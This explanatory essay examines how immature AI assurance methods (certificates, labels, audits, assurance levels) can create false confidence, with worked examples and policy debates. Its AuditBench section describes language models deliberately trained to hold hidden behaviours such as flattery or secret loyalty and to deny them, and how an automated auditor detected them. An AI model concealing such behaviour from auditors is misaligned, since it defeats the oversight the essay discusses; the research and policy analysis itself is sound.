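# False confidence from immature assurance of AI products

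## What assurance is, and how trust in it can exceed the evidence

AI assurance is the work of producing and communicating evidence that an AI product meets a stated claim about its safety or quality. Developers do some of this work on their own products, and testing firms, professional services companies and government laboratories do much of the rest. The term comes from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) lists three activities: measuring how a system behaves, evaluating the measurements against a benchmark or a rule, and communicating the outcome to people who must decide whether to rely on the system. The industry is young, but the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) put the British market at more than 524 companies and about £1.01 billion of value added in 2024.

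Many of the methods on sale are unproven, in that nobody has shown how often they find the faults that matter. The government concedes in the same roadmap that the quality of the services on offer is unclear. A buyer who sees a certificate or a passed test may not know this, and may develop false confidence, which is more trust in the product than the evidence supports. False confidence is an old problem in other industries. *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) describes safety activities that give unwarranted assurance, and finds them in both accident histories and everyday safety work. The remedies proposed for AI range from using the methods now and improving them in service, to introducing them in stages, to waiting until they are proven.

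### The main terms

Take a tool that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the doctor's note, which the doctor then reads and signs.

Verification means checking the tool against a written specification, by proof or by test. If the specification requires every drug the doctor names to appear in the note with its dose, engineers can run the tool on 500 recorded consultations and count the omissions. For some narrow properties they can write a mathematical proof instead, which is formal verification. (Usage varies. Some writers on auditing use "verification" for confirming any specific claim, whether or not a specification exists.)

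Validation means checking that the tool does its job in real use. A note can list every drug correctly and still bury the patient's allergy in the last paragraph, or the tool can work well on clean recordings and badly in a noisy ward. A draft specification on testing AI from the international standards bodies ISO/IEC makes the same distinction between meeting system specifications and meeting users' needs. The US standards agency NIST defines validation in terms of a specific intended use, so validating a tool for family doctors does not make it valid for psychiatrists. Tests need validation too, because a test can run flawlessly and still measure the wrong thing.

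Certification is a third party's statement that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. It matters which of the three the certifier assessed. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, and a certificate against it is not a finding about the accuracy of any note an AI product drafts. A hospital's purchasing manager could easily mistake one for the other.

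Even a certificate for the product itself may cover less than it seems to. Common Criteria is a long-established international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. In the interview *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (Zorz, 2026), Mariia Bakhtina of Masaryk University explained that under this scheme an accredited laboratory evaluates one version of a product, in one configuration, against security claims that the vendor wrote. She agreed that most people take "certified" to mean that the product meets all the criteria it should.

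A label is a short public sign, such as a seal or a grade, that reports the result of an assessment. For the note-taking tool, it might be a badge on the vendor's website. The badge has no room to state the scope of the assessment, meaning which version, uses and risks the assessors covered and which they left out.

An audit is an independent assessment of a product or an organisation against stated criteria. Auditors of the note-taking tool might test it, read the developer's incident logs and interview staff. How far their conclusion can be relied on depends on what they saw, and an assurance level is a grade of that reliability. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* for the companies that build the most capable models. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company chooses to provide, while at the highest, the auditor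 can rule out significant deception by the company. The researchers place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible.

### What makes a method immature

The most basic gap is not knowing a test's detection rate, the share of real faults it finds. Measuring this rate requires running the test on products whose faults are already known, which has only recently begun for AI. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have one hidden behaviour each, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and trained them further not to admit it. Another language model, acting as an automated auditor, then questioned each one and submitted ten guesses about what was wrong. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with its best additional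 tool.

Results varied widely around the average. With the best tool, the auditor succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder of two kinds of concealment training. The tool's advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned from demonstrations and had received the tougher concealment training. So the detection rate depends on how the fault got there, which an auditor of a real product will usually not know. The figures may also overstate how well the method works, since the auditor knew there was something to find and had ten guesses. But the auditor was a small model, and a stronger one might do better. The experiment also gives no rate of false alarms, because every model in the set had a planted fault.

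Tests can also be too narrow. A test may be very good at finding the faults it is designed to detect and still leave out most of what happens in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the resulting difference between performance in pre-release tests and performance in the world an "evaluation gap". It cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Assessors can also make what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, which is drawing a conclusion about a whole system after examining only one component. An example would be judging the whole note-taking tool after testing its language model but not its microphone.

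AI assurance also lacks an agreed standard. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that no major framework for regulating AI states "acceptable risk" as a number or supplies a technical method for checking it. It proposes that a public authority set a maximum probability of failure and the range of conditions over which it must hold, and that the developer then show by statistical testing that the product complies. The paper demonstrates this on an automatic emergency braking system, which is much easier to specify than a chatbot, and leaves general-purpose models as an open problem. Official standards are slow in coming. ISO/IEC's draft on verification and validation went back to committee in October 2025. The UK government wrote in 2024 that "without standards we have advice, not assurance", and a year later held back from certifying assurance processes, partly because a certificate might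 imply a consensus that does not exist.

Finally, assurance results go out of date as developers replace the underlying model, edit its instructions or connect it to new software, and as users find new uses for it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want each finding to include the conditions under which it stays valid. In an analysis of security-certified products by Bakhtina's team, about six in ten of the vulnerabilities matched to products other than smartcards became public after the certification date. Some of those flaws were presumably missed by the laboratory during the evaluation rather than introduced by later changes. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, point to critical vulnerabilities in products with high assurance levels, including flaws that let attackers recover private cryptographic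 keys. A high assurance level indicates how much work went into the evaluation, but not how many faults the evaluation would catch.

### How a reader over-reads a pass

A buyer who does not know a test's detection rate cannot tell how likely a product that passed is to be faulty. Suppose, using invented figures, that a tester checks 100 products and 20 of them have a serious fault. The test finds the fault in 40% of the faulty products and passes every sound one, so it catches 8 faulty products and misses 12. Those 12 go on the market with the 80 sound products, so 12 of the 92 products that passed, or 13%, are faulty.

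Now suppose the buyer assumes, as people tend to when they hear "tested", that the test finds nearly all faults, say 95%. If that were true, 19 of the 20 faulty products would fail and one would be among the 81 that pass. The buyer would therefore think a product that passed had about a 1% chance of being faulty, when the actual chance is 13%.

In general, if a share *p* of products is faulty and the test finds a share *d* of the faults, without false alarms, then

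share of passed products that are faulty = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

With *p* at 20%, the average detection rates of 35.5% and 58.0% from *AuditBench* give about 14% and 9.5%, respectively. The assumed detection rate of 40% lies between the two *AuditBench* rates, so it is realistic for at least one kind of AI audit.

The test in the example is useful, because a pass lowers the chance that a product is faulty from 20% to 13%. A buyer who knew the detection rate could use the result sensibly, perhaps by running a trial before relying on the product. The harm comes from believing the chance is 1% when it is 13%, and better information about the test would correct that belief even if the test itself did not improve. The share of products that are faulty to begin with also matters. If only 2 of the 100 had been faulty, about 1.2% of those passing would be faulty, and the test's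 weakness would hardly show. A good record among passed products may therefore mean only that most of the products were sound before testing.

### Fraud and residual risk

Nobody lied in that example. Fraud, such as a developer forging test results or an auditor taking money to hide a finding, calls for investigators and penalties. Those would not help the buyer here, because an honest tester with a 40% detection rate still passes 12 faulty products. Sellers who know that the test is weak and let buyers believe otherwise are harder to classify. Whether or not that is legally deception, the buyer's estimate is wrong by the same amount.

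People have long expected too much of financial audits, even honest ones. Auditors speak of an "expectations gap" between what the public believes an audit guarantees, such as the absence of fraud, and the more limited job that auditors do.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after a competent assessment, and it is not a fault in the assessment. *Assurance of artificial intelligence and autonomous systems*, from the British defence laboratory Dstl, states that assurance guarantees neither trustworthiness nor complete safety, and that assessors who find no negative evidence have probably not looked hard enough. If the tester publishes the 13% figure and a buyer accepts it, then getting one of the 12 bad products is bad luck. A buyer who expects 1% has false confidence, even if they get one of the 80 sound products and never have a problem. Measuring false confidence therefore requires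 comparing what people believed with what the evidence supported at the time, not just counting accidents.

### From misplaced trust to harm

A mistaken belief does no damage until somebody acts on it. With AI products, people act on it mainly by checking the output less and by using the product more. A simple formula keeps track of both:

harm = uses × failure rate × share of failures the user does not catch

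In another example with invented figures, doctors use the note-taking tool for 1,000 consultations. A serious error appears in 2% of the drafts, or 20 of them. The doctors miss half of these errors when they read the drafts, so 10 end up in patients' records. An outside assessor then checks the tool, the developer fixes some of the problems the assessor finds, and the share of drafts with a serious error falls to 1.5%.

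| Situation | Uses | Failure rate | Share missed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 1,000 | 2% | 50% | 10 |
| After it, doctors as careful as before | 1,000 | 1.5% | 50% | 7.5 |
| After it, break-even | 1,000 | 1.5% | 67% | 10 |
| After it, doctors less careful | 1,000 | 1.5% | 70% | 10.5 |
| After it, doctors less careful and use higher | 1,200 | 1.5% | 70% | 12.6 |

If the doctors read as closely as before, the check prevents a quarter of the harm. If they relax and miss 70% of the 15 remaining errors, 10.5 errors cause harm, and patients are slightly worse off than with the unchecked tool. The break-even point is a miss rate of 67%, because two-thirds of 15 is 10, the same harm as without the check. If use also rises to 1,200 consultations, the harm reaches 12.6.

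The formula is crude because it treats all failures as equally bad and leaves out the benefits of the extra 200 consultations, including avoiding any errors doctors would have made typing those notes themselves. Most of the increase from 10 to 12.6 comes from the extra consultations, since harm per 100 consultations rises only from 1.00 to 1.05.

Doctors can also reach the break-even point without becoming less careful. Suppose that the 20 original errors were 10 glaring ones, which doctors always caught, and 10 subtle ones, which they always missed. A check that removes five glaring errors leaves 15, of which doctors miss 10, or 67%. The check has prevented no harm, because doctors would have caught those five errors anyway. A rise in the share missed is therefore not proof by itself that users have become less careful. To test for that, a good study has to give people the same errors with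 and without the assurance.

Assurance can lower the failure rate in the formula only if somebody acts on the findings, by repairing the product or keeping it off the market. Brundage and colleagues report, for example, that government testers in the UK and the US found safety problems in AI models before release and that the developers then addressed them. It is harder to say how much the failure rate fell.

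Assurance may lower vigilance, meaning how closely users watch and check the output. One reason to worry is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid when it is wrong or to miss what it fails to flag. Surveys of trust can't show whether this happens, because trust and vigilance can change separately. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), 45 people used chatbots with a tool that pointed out risks such as overconfident answers. Thirty-eight reported becoming more cautious while still finding AI useful, and their overall trust showed no measurable change. Their caution was self-reported, not measured by errors caught, but the results suggest that users can check more without trusting less. Users may also be able to check less without trusting more, and a survey of trust would miss that.

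The UK government expects assurance to increase confidence in AI and so support its adoption, and *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 post on the OECD's AI policy site, predicts the same effect from better evaluation. Experiments with labels test part of this expectation. If the expectation is right, the 1,200 consultations in the last row of the table are an aim of the policy, and the product has to improve enough to offset the extra use. With doctors still missing half of the errors, the failure rate would have to drop from 2% to below 1.67% before total harm fell.

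## The case for using immature methods now, and the case for waiting

People who want outsiders to assess AI products now and people who want to wait mostly agree that the methods are weak. They disagree about what happens once buyers, courts and legislators rely on them. Those who want to wait object when sellers and lawmakers use the results to justify steps such as a public seal, protection from lawsuits or the repeal of another law before anyone has shown that the tests work. Few of them want developers to stop testing.

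### Products ship whether or not anyone checks them

The simplest argument for using immature methods now is that without them there is often no outside check. The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy group, complains in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims about AI systems still rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies choose. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, argues in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that government cannot keep pace with the technology and that nobody should trust industry to "grade its own homework".

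Small buyers have the most to gain. The European think tank interface observes that carmakers have enough bargaining power to demand extensive certifications from their suppliers, whereas a start-up that builds on a large AI company's model usually has to accept the model as offered or go without it. Similarly, a hospital group can run its own trial of the note-taking tool before buying, but a practice with two doctors probably can't. If an outside test that finds 40% of faults cuts the chance of a faulty product from 20% to 13%, the small practice gets an improvement it could not have produced itself.

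Critics can answer that the alternative is seldom "no check", because developers already test their own products. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the companies that build the most capable models, describes outside assessments as a complement to that internal work. The value of an outside test therefore depends on how many faults it finds that the developer's tests missed. If the outsider runs much the same benchmarks as the developer, that number could be close to zero. The website would then display the seal even though the chance of a fault after a pass was still near 20%.

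Careful buyers also ask questions, run a trial or stay away when a product has no seal. If a seal leads them to skip these precautions, the assessment behind it has to find enough faults to make up for the lost caution. This objection matters little for the two-doctor practice, which was not going to run a trial anyway, but it matters a good deal for the hospital group.

### Methods improve through use

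Fathom argues in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that every recognised assurance profession grew out of hard experience rather than a finished design. The closest parallel it offers is financial auditing in the US. Before the securities laws of 1933 and 1934, investors had no standard way to verify what companies said about their finances. Common accounting principles, licences for accountants and an oversight board followed over decades, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act only after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. Robert Trager and Ray Eitel-Porter, writing in Tech Monitor, cite an earlier example, the first classification of ships by seaworthiness in 1764, which merchants, investors and insurers came to rely on.

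AI assurance needs this kind of experience. According to *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), few of the existing resources for evaluating AI come with evidence that they are usable or effective in practice. Collecting that evidence requires people to use the methods. A Washington Examiner article, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, makes an extreme version of this argument. It supports a bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan under which the US government would license private verifiers for the most powerful models. The article's reason for not simply paying government scientists to run the tests is that "the tests don't exist yet" and somebody has to build the science fast.

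Fathom's own history shows the main difficulty with this. By its account, the institutions of assurance usually arose in response to market failures and crises, so the lessons came from investors' and customers' losses. Enron's accounts passed an audit almost seventy years after the first securities laws. Use improves a method only if somebody discovers that a product that passed was faulty, the assessor hears about it, and the assessor has a reason to care. An insurer who trusted a bad ship classification found out when the ship sank, but a doctor who overlooks an error in an AI-drafted note may never find out, in which case neither will the assessor.

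Assessors also have to build on each other's experience. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance work as fragmented and largely ad hoc. If each assessor invents a private method and keeps the results confidential, the field could learn very little from ten years of using these methods.

Those who favour waiting can also argue that methods can mature without a public scheme. *AuditBench* measured detection rates on models with planted faults, and no buyer had to rely on the results. But planted faults may be easier or harder to find than real ones, so the methods must eventually be tested on real products. A developer could let auditors practise on a product without advertising the audit. Auditors would gain experience without buyers relying on a badge, but this would not help buyers who have no other check.

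### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that is now called the Collingridge dilemma. People can change a technology cheaply while it is new, but they do not yet know its effects. By the time they do, firms, users and lawmakers have adapted to it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

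Supporters of early use argue that acting is easier now than it will be later. A hospital writing its first purchasing rules for AI can require an incident log by adding one clause to the contract. In ten years, vendors may have built their products, prices and insurance around not keeping one. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, lists serious unsettled questions about a proposed US oversight body, including who would pay for it and whether its access to AI systems would depend on a company's goodwill. It concludes that these are "not reasons to delay" but requirements for the design. Some governments have already acted. California, for example, created standards and a registry for independent AI assessors in September 2026, according to *California Creates Independent AI Assessor Framework* (Abdullahi, 2026).

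But the dilemma also applies to assurance schemes. A certificate is easy to change when it is new, but at that point nobody knows whether its tests find the faults that matter. Later, the companies that paid for it will defend it, purchasing rules will cite it, and assessors will have trained their staff to issue it. The Council on Foreign Relations concedes that poor design choices could produce an institution that needs rebuilding after its first crisis of confidence.

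Collingridge's advice for deciding in ignorance was to prefer choices whose errors people can discover early and correct easily. That advice supports running an immature audit as a trial and publishing what it missed, and weighs against writing the same audit into a statute that overrides other laws, even though both count as "using the method now".

### Buyers who cannot tell good products from bad

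In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how a market can fail when buyers cannot judge quality. Buyers will pay only what an average product is worth, so sellers of good products, which cost more to make, leave. Average quality then falls, buyers offer even less, and eventually mostly bad products, or "lemons", remain. A label that sorts products by quality, even roughly, might stop this decline.

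Trager and Eitel-Porter make the related point that consumers and businesses often name lack of trust as the main barrier to adopting AI. They cite a finding from TrustedSite, which sells third-party badges for websites, that 83% of consumers would be more likely to trust a site with one. The finding encourages supporters of using immature methods now, but it should worry critics just as much, because it doesn't measure whether the sites with badges deserve the trust.

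Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, built an artificial market to find out what a partly informative label does. They recruited 330 people online and gave each of them 30 decisions: ten on whether a skin image showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned 30 coins for a right answer and learned the result each time. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15% of the time. (One sentence in the paper gives 15% as the lemons' error rate, but the payoffs work only if it is their success rate.)

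The researchers set the number of lemons at three, six or nine out of ten. Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy score. The score was high for every good system and for a third of the lemons, because a system with poor training data can still do well on a benchmark. Each of these six combinations had 50 participants. Another 30 participants had nine lemons out of ten and saw both accuracy and data quality, so they could identify the one good system with certainty.

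The accuracy score works like an immature test that finds two-thirds of the faulty products and never fails a sound one. The researchers compared participants with an ideal decision-maker who uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence. Here the rule is the same as the earlier formula for the share of passed products that are faulty, with *p* as the share of lemons and *d* as two-thirds.

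The ideal decision-maker hands over a decision only if the AI is likely to do better than a person. From earlier studies, the researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. The stated probabilities give these results:

| Lemons out of ten | Chance that a high-scoring system is good | Right answers from a system picked at random | Right answers from a high-scoring system | Best choice for someone right 55% of the time |
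|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 87.5% | 67.5% | 80.6% | Hand over, with or without the score |
| 6 | 66.7% | 45.0% | 65.0% | Hand over only with the score |
| 9 | 25.0% | 22.5% | 33.8% | Answer alone |

The score helped when lemons were not too common. For every ten decisions, participants who saw it earned about 36 more coins in the market with three lemons and 24 more in the market with six, or roughly 1.2 and 0.8 extra right answers. The benefit was large enough to offset almost all the damage from increasing the number of lemons from three to six. With nine lemons, the gain was 8 coins, too small to distinguish from chance.

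All of this came from choosing better systems. Participants who saw the score did not hand over measurably more decisions than those who did not, which counts against the idea that a label will stop buyers from avoiding good products. Even participants with full information, who could see which system was right 90% of the time, handed over only 57.7% of their decisions and earned nearly a fifth less than they could have. Something other than missing information held them back, perhaps overconfidence or a wish to stay in control.

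The market with nine lemons comes closest to what critics fear. Three out of four high-scoring systems were lemons, and the best policy was to ignore them all. Participants still handed over about a third of their decisions, whether or not they had the score. Those without the score also underestimated how many lemons there were, and 30 rounds of feedback did little to correct this.

The experiment is good evidence that a weak test can help people choose when they know how weak it is. Real buyers seldom know this, though published assurance levels might one day give them similar information. Erlei and colleagues acknowledge that they fixed the label's error rate and made it public, and that people in a real market may not be able to trust such labels fully. The simulated sellers also could not tune their products to the score. Participants either handed over a decision completely or kept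 it, so the experiment could not measure whether a label makes people check an AI's answers less carefully.

### Audit-washing

Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu described the main fear about using immature methods now in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), a paper for the German Marshall Fund. An inadequate audit, or one without clear standards, can give false assurance that a company complies with norms and laws. The company then takes credit for responsible behaviour without doing the work, as in greenwashing. A harmful practice also becomes harder to challenge because it has passed an audit.

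Assessments can become lax without any bribery. The developer usually chooses and pays the assessor. A strict assessor costs more and is more likely to fail the product, and buyers who can't tell a strict assessment from a lax one will not pay extra for the strict one. This is Akerlof's lemons problem, applied to audits instead of products. *Required Evaluations*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, quotes a commenter who thought that market incentives, if they have any effect, probably favour lax audits. Many assessors are also small, as Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out, so they can easily become financially dependent on the companies they assess.

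An audit's criteria can be equally flattering to the developer. In a comment in NTIA's *AI System Evaluations*, the US trade union federation AFL-CIO complained that certifications generally show only whether a developer followed guidelines it promised to follow, typically written by the developer or its industry.

Rules on independence are supposed to prevent the worst of this, but they may lend credibility to compromised work. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, makes this criticism of the guidelines of the AI Evaluator Forum, a body for outside evaluators. He argues that their check on employment overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that they cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. In his invented example, a man gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves the company, and sets up an evaluation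 organisation with money from their father's charity. The father has also been asked to invest in the company. During the evaluation, the sister offers the man a job at four times his salary. The example illustrates gaps Bak-Coleman sees in the rules and is not evidence that any evaluator has behaved this way.

Audit-washing is an incomplete argument for waiting, because better tests do not reduce conflicts of interest. Even a test that finds 95% of faults is of little use if the assessor wants to please the client. The remedy is to change who chooses and pays assessors, which governments could start doing now. The Federation of American Scientists wants an independent clearinghouse to handle accreditation and funding for this reason. Companies that face no audit also keep advertising their own test results, so a weak audit should be compared with that advertising rather than with no claims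 at all.

The charge of false confidence is strongest when an audit persuades people whom marketing would not have persuaded. A hospital's lawyers may discount a vendor's brochure but accept a certificate from an outside firm, even if both rest on the same tests.

### Stronger rules that a weak scheme can displace

Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes a model that would give companies some immunity from legal challenges over harms if they proved they met safety standards. Fathom has promoted a version with voluntary testing by outside panels, including through a California bill, SB 813.

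The harm done by such a reward depends heavily on the test's detection rate. In the earlier example of 100 products, 20 of them faulty, a test that finds 40% of faults passes 12 faulty products. Without immunity, the makers of all 12 have to worry about lawsuits. Full immunity removes that worry for the very faults the test cannot find, so the makers lose one reason to look for them. A test that finds 95% of faults would give immunity to only one faulty product. Immunity that might be tolerable with a mature method could therefore do serious damage with an immature one. Partial immunity would do the same kind of damage, but less of it.

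Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, raises a larger version of the problem in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). She reviews, provision by provision, the blueprint OpenAI published on 2 June 2026 for a federal law on the most capable AI models. The law would require companies to evaluate severe risks, publish reports, hire annual auditors and submit new models for testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body. It would also override state laws on the same risks. Khan objects that the blueprint's most important duties rest on methods and deliverables that "do not yet exist". She means agreed ways to evaluate the listed dangers, measures of how far AI is speeding up its own development or escaping control, and a supply of certified assessors.

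She worries that Congress could override state laws before the federal replacement works. Overriding them takes a single vote, but building the tests will take years. Laws already in force, such as California's SB 53, which carries penalties, could disappear in the meantime.

Khan finds other commitments in the blueprint that cannot yet be fully met. The blueprint does not define "severe risk", although the term triggers duties on evaluation, whistleblowing and liability. Another term, "critical safety incident", reminds her of a 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years later, officials still had not settled on a definition of a reportable incident. CAISI would develop its methods with the companies it measures. It could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. An outsider might then assume that the model had passed a federal evaluation,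 when in fact CAISI had run out of time.

Khan and the Washington Examiner article both start from the fact that the tests are missing. The article argues for licensing people to invent them, while Khan argues against setting aside state law until they work. The two positions are compatible if Congress licenses the verifiers and leaves state law alone in the meantime.

The best answer to the displacement argument is that there may be no regulation to displace. According to Axios, certification with immunity could spread among the states because meaningful federal regulation of AI seemed unlikely. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, while company executives signed a safety accord with the White House. A scheme can also add enforcement. Under the Obernolte-Trahan bill, as the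 Washington Examiner describes it, verifiers would report to CAISI at least twice a year, and an attorney general could ask a court to block a product that a verifier found too dangerous. But a bill that seems to have no chance this year may have one in three years, and legislators may then feel less pressure to pass it if a voluntary scheme seems to be handling the problem.

### Effort that goes where the assessors look

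Assessors can verify some claims much more easily than others. A growing number of researchers are developing cryptographic and statistical methods that let a company prove a specific claim without revealing its model. For example, a developer might prove that the model it sells is the one that scored 92% on a benchmark. *Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) examines the assumptions behind these methods and argues that turning a messy governance problem into something a computer can check involves systematic fallacies. These leave loopholes for dishonest developers, the paper argues, and lead people to misplace their trust in the verification process. Even if the developer's proof is flawless, the benchmark could be a poor guide to how the model performs on a noisy hospital ward.

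An honest developer faces a related temptation to spend effort where improvement will be visible. In an invented example, the note-taking tool makes 20 serious errors in 1,000 drafts, of which 10 are omitted drugs and 10 are allergies listed only at the end of the note. A certificate covers only omitted drugs, so the developer moves engineers to that problem. Omissions fall to 4, but allergy errors rise to 15. The certified measure has improved by 60%, while total errors have fallen only from 20 to 19. Moving fewer engineers would have reduced total errors further, but moving more would have made the tool worse than it was at the start.

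Companies can also set themselves easier standards. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* criticises a New York law that makes it a violation for a developer to break its own safety framework. A developer that promises little can comply more easily, so the law rewards modest promises. Khan says the annual audits in OpenAI's blueprint have a similar weakness, since they would test whether the company followed its own framework, not whether its public report was complete.

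These objections are to the choice of target more than to early use. Without a scheme, developers still put effort into what others can see, usually published benchmark scores and features that sell. A certificate that shifts some of that effort towards omitted drugs may be an improvement, provided that the effort was not previously going to allergy errors.

### The Center for Democracy and Technology's conditions

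The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US digital rights group, supports outside assessment only if governments design it carefully. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) lists eight factors that such assessment needs to be effective. A companion article, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), warns that a poorly built system could miss the most consequential mechanisms of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than it protects people. CDT's cautionary example is New York City's 2021 hiring-tool audit law, whose scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

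Each of these failures implies a requirement for the scheme. Assessors of the note-taking tool would have to examine both its transcription accuracy and what happens when a tired doctor signs a draft without reading it. They would also have to find out which patients its errors harm most, for instance people whose accents it handles badly. Patients harmed by the tool would need a way to seek redress that the vendor could not block by producing a certificate.

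CDT also explains that the conditions are hard to meet because researchers still struggle to build evaluations that reliably measure what they are supposed to, nobody can fully predict how people will use a system, and experts disagree about which risks matter most. All three difficulties are smaller for a product with one well-defined use than for a general-purpose model. A government could therefore reasonably start assessing note-taking tools while withholding a safety certificate from the underlying model.

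Narrow assessments also have advantages. CDT (2025) observed that measuring a system against a defined standard can be very effective at prompting specific actions, such as forcing repairs or deciding whether a product may enter the market. A broad inquiry may reveal more about a product's effects, but it gives a regulator less to enforce.

### Concessions, and the facts in dispute

Supporters of early use concede that the methods have serious weaknesses. The Washington Examiner article says that nobody can tell when testers have done enough to call a system safe. Trager and Eitel-Porter, who want labels for AI products, complain that assessors have many benchmarks to choose from and no agreement on which is best. If so, two products with the same label may have undergone quite different tests.

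The critics concede that some measures are ready. Khan thinks transparency rules are the part of OpenAI's blueprint that governments could introduce soonest, because companies already publish safety frameworks and reports that could serve as templates. She would also have the rules specify what these documents must contain and require a confidential, unredacted copy for the regulator. CDT accepts that outsiders could reduce conflicts of interest and bring expertise that an internal team lacks. Paris and colleagues want researchers to rebuild verification with help from other disciplines and with non-technical methods.

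What remains is largely a dispute about how people and institutions behave, and evidence can settle much of it.

The two sides disagree about how early labels would affect buyers. If buyers put less trust in a label that rests on little evidence, early labelling should help them choose, as the accuracy score did in the artificial market. If they read any pass as a promise of safety, the label makes them trust the product too much. To find out which happens, researchers need to show people the same product with labels based on different amounts of evidence, and see whether people trust it more when there is more evidence.

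Supporters and critics of early use also disagree about how assurance affects users' vigilance. Suppose users miss 50% of a tool's serious errors, and an assessment removes a quarter of those errors. The assessment reduces harm if users keep reading the output as carefully as before, but the benefit is gone if they start to miss 67% of the errors that remain. Supporters have to show that users stay below that sort of threshold, while critics have to show that the assurance itself makes users careless, and not only long experience with a tool that is usually right.

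Once a certificate exists, regulators and large buyers may scrutinize products less, or they may use it as a starting point for harder questions. Evidence of which they do could come from comparing how often regulators inspect and how many buyers run their own trials before and after a scheme begins, and from whether legislators drop stronger bills. If nobody was inspecting beforehand, a scheme can do little harm by reducing scrutiny.

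Finally, supporters expect weak assurance schemes to improve, while critics expect them to become entrenched because companies profit from them. Growth in the number of certificates would fit either prediction. A better measure is whether assessors catch a larger share of known faults after five years than they did at the start. This comparison requires someone to have recorded the faults that assessors missed.

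## The case for staged use, with claims limited to the evidence

Some researchers and officials would start using immature methods now rather than wait, but would let the claims, trust and legal benefits that follow from a pass grow only as the methods are shown to work. For example, if a test found 40% of faulty products, its assessors would publish that figure, and a hospital could use a pass to shorten its list of candidate products. The vendor could not advertise its product as "certified safe" or use the pass as a defence in court. If later trials showed that an improved version of the test found 95% of faulty products, a regulator might accept a pass in place of one of its own checks.

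Staged use works only if someone decides in advance what a seller may claim at each stage and what evidence would move a product to a higher or lower stage.

### Audit levels that limit what the auditor may claim

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for the companies with the most capable AI, and they tie the auditor's conclusion at each level to the access the auditor had. At the lowest level, AAL-1, auditors query the model through an API, the interface that customers' software uses. They run private tests for dangerous abilities and largely take the company's word for how it trained the model. After three weeks, an auditor might report finding no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

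At AAL-2, auditors see some of the system's internals, repeat a sample of the company's tests, and interview staff to learn whether the company follows its written rules. They also check that the model they tested is the one customers get. AAL-3 auditors would have full access for several years and the authority to examine anything, and somebody other than the company would pay them. AAL-4 auditors would assume that the company might cheat, so they would rely on unannounced inspections, tamper-evident logs and several independent teams. The researchers borrow this standard of proof from arms control.

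| Level | Duration | Rough cost | What auditors could still miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Abilities that take skill to draw out, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | Now |
| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | Problems in systems outside the sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
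| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception, compromised hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

The costs are rough estimates, and the researchers assumed new investment for every date after the first. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

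As with security-certified products, a higher level means that the assessors did more work, not that they have a higher proven detection rate. Researchers could measure that rate for each level on models with planted faults, as in *AuditBench*, and publish it beside the level. Until they do, the case for placing more trust in a higher level depends on the plausible assumption that auditors find more faults when they see more.

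Brundage and colleagues also want certificates to lapse when the conditions behind them change, such as the model version or the safety settings. Each certificate would specify how large a change requires a new assessment. After such a change, the certificate would drop to a lower grade or carry a warning until auditors had reassessed the product. If the vendor of the note-taking tool replaced its language model, for example, the badge on its website might change to "under review" the same day.

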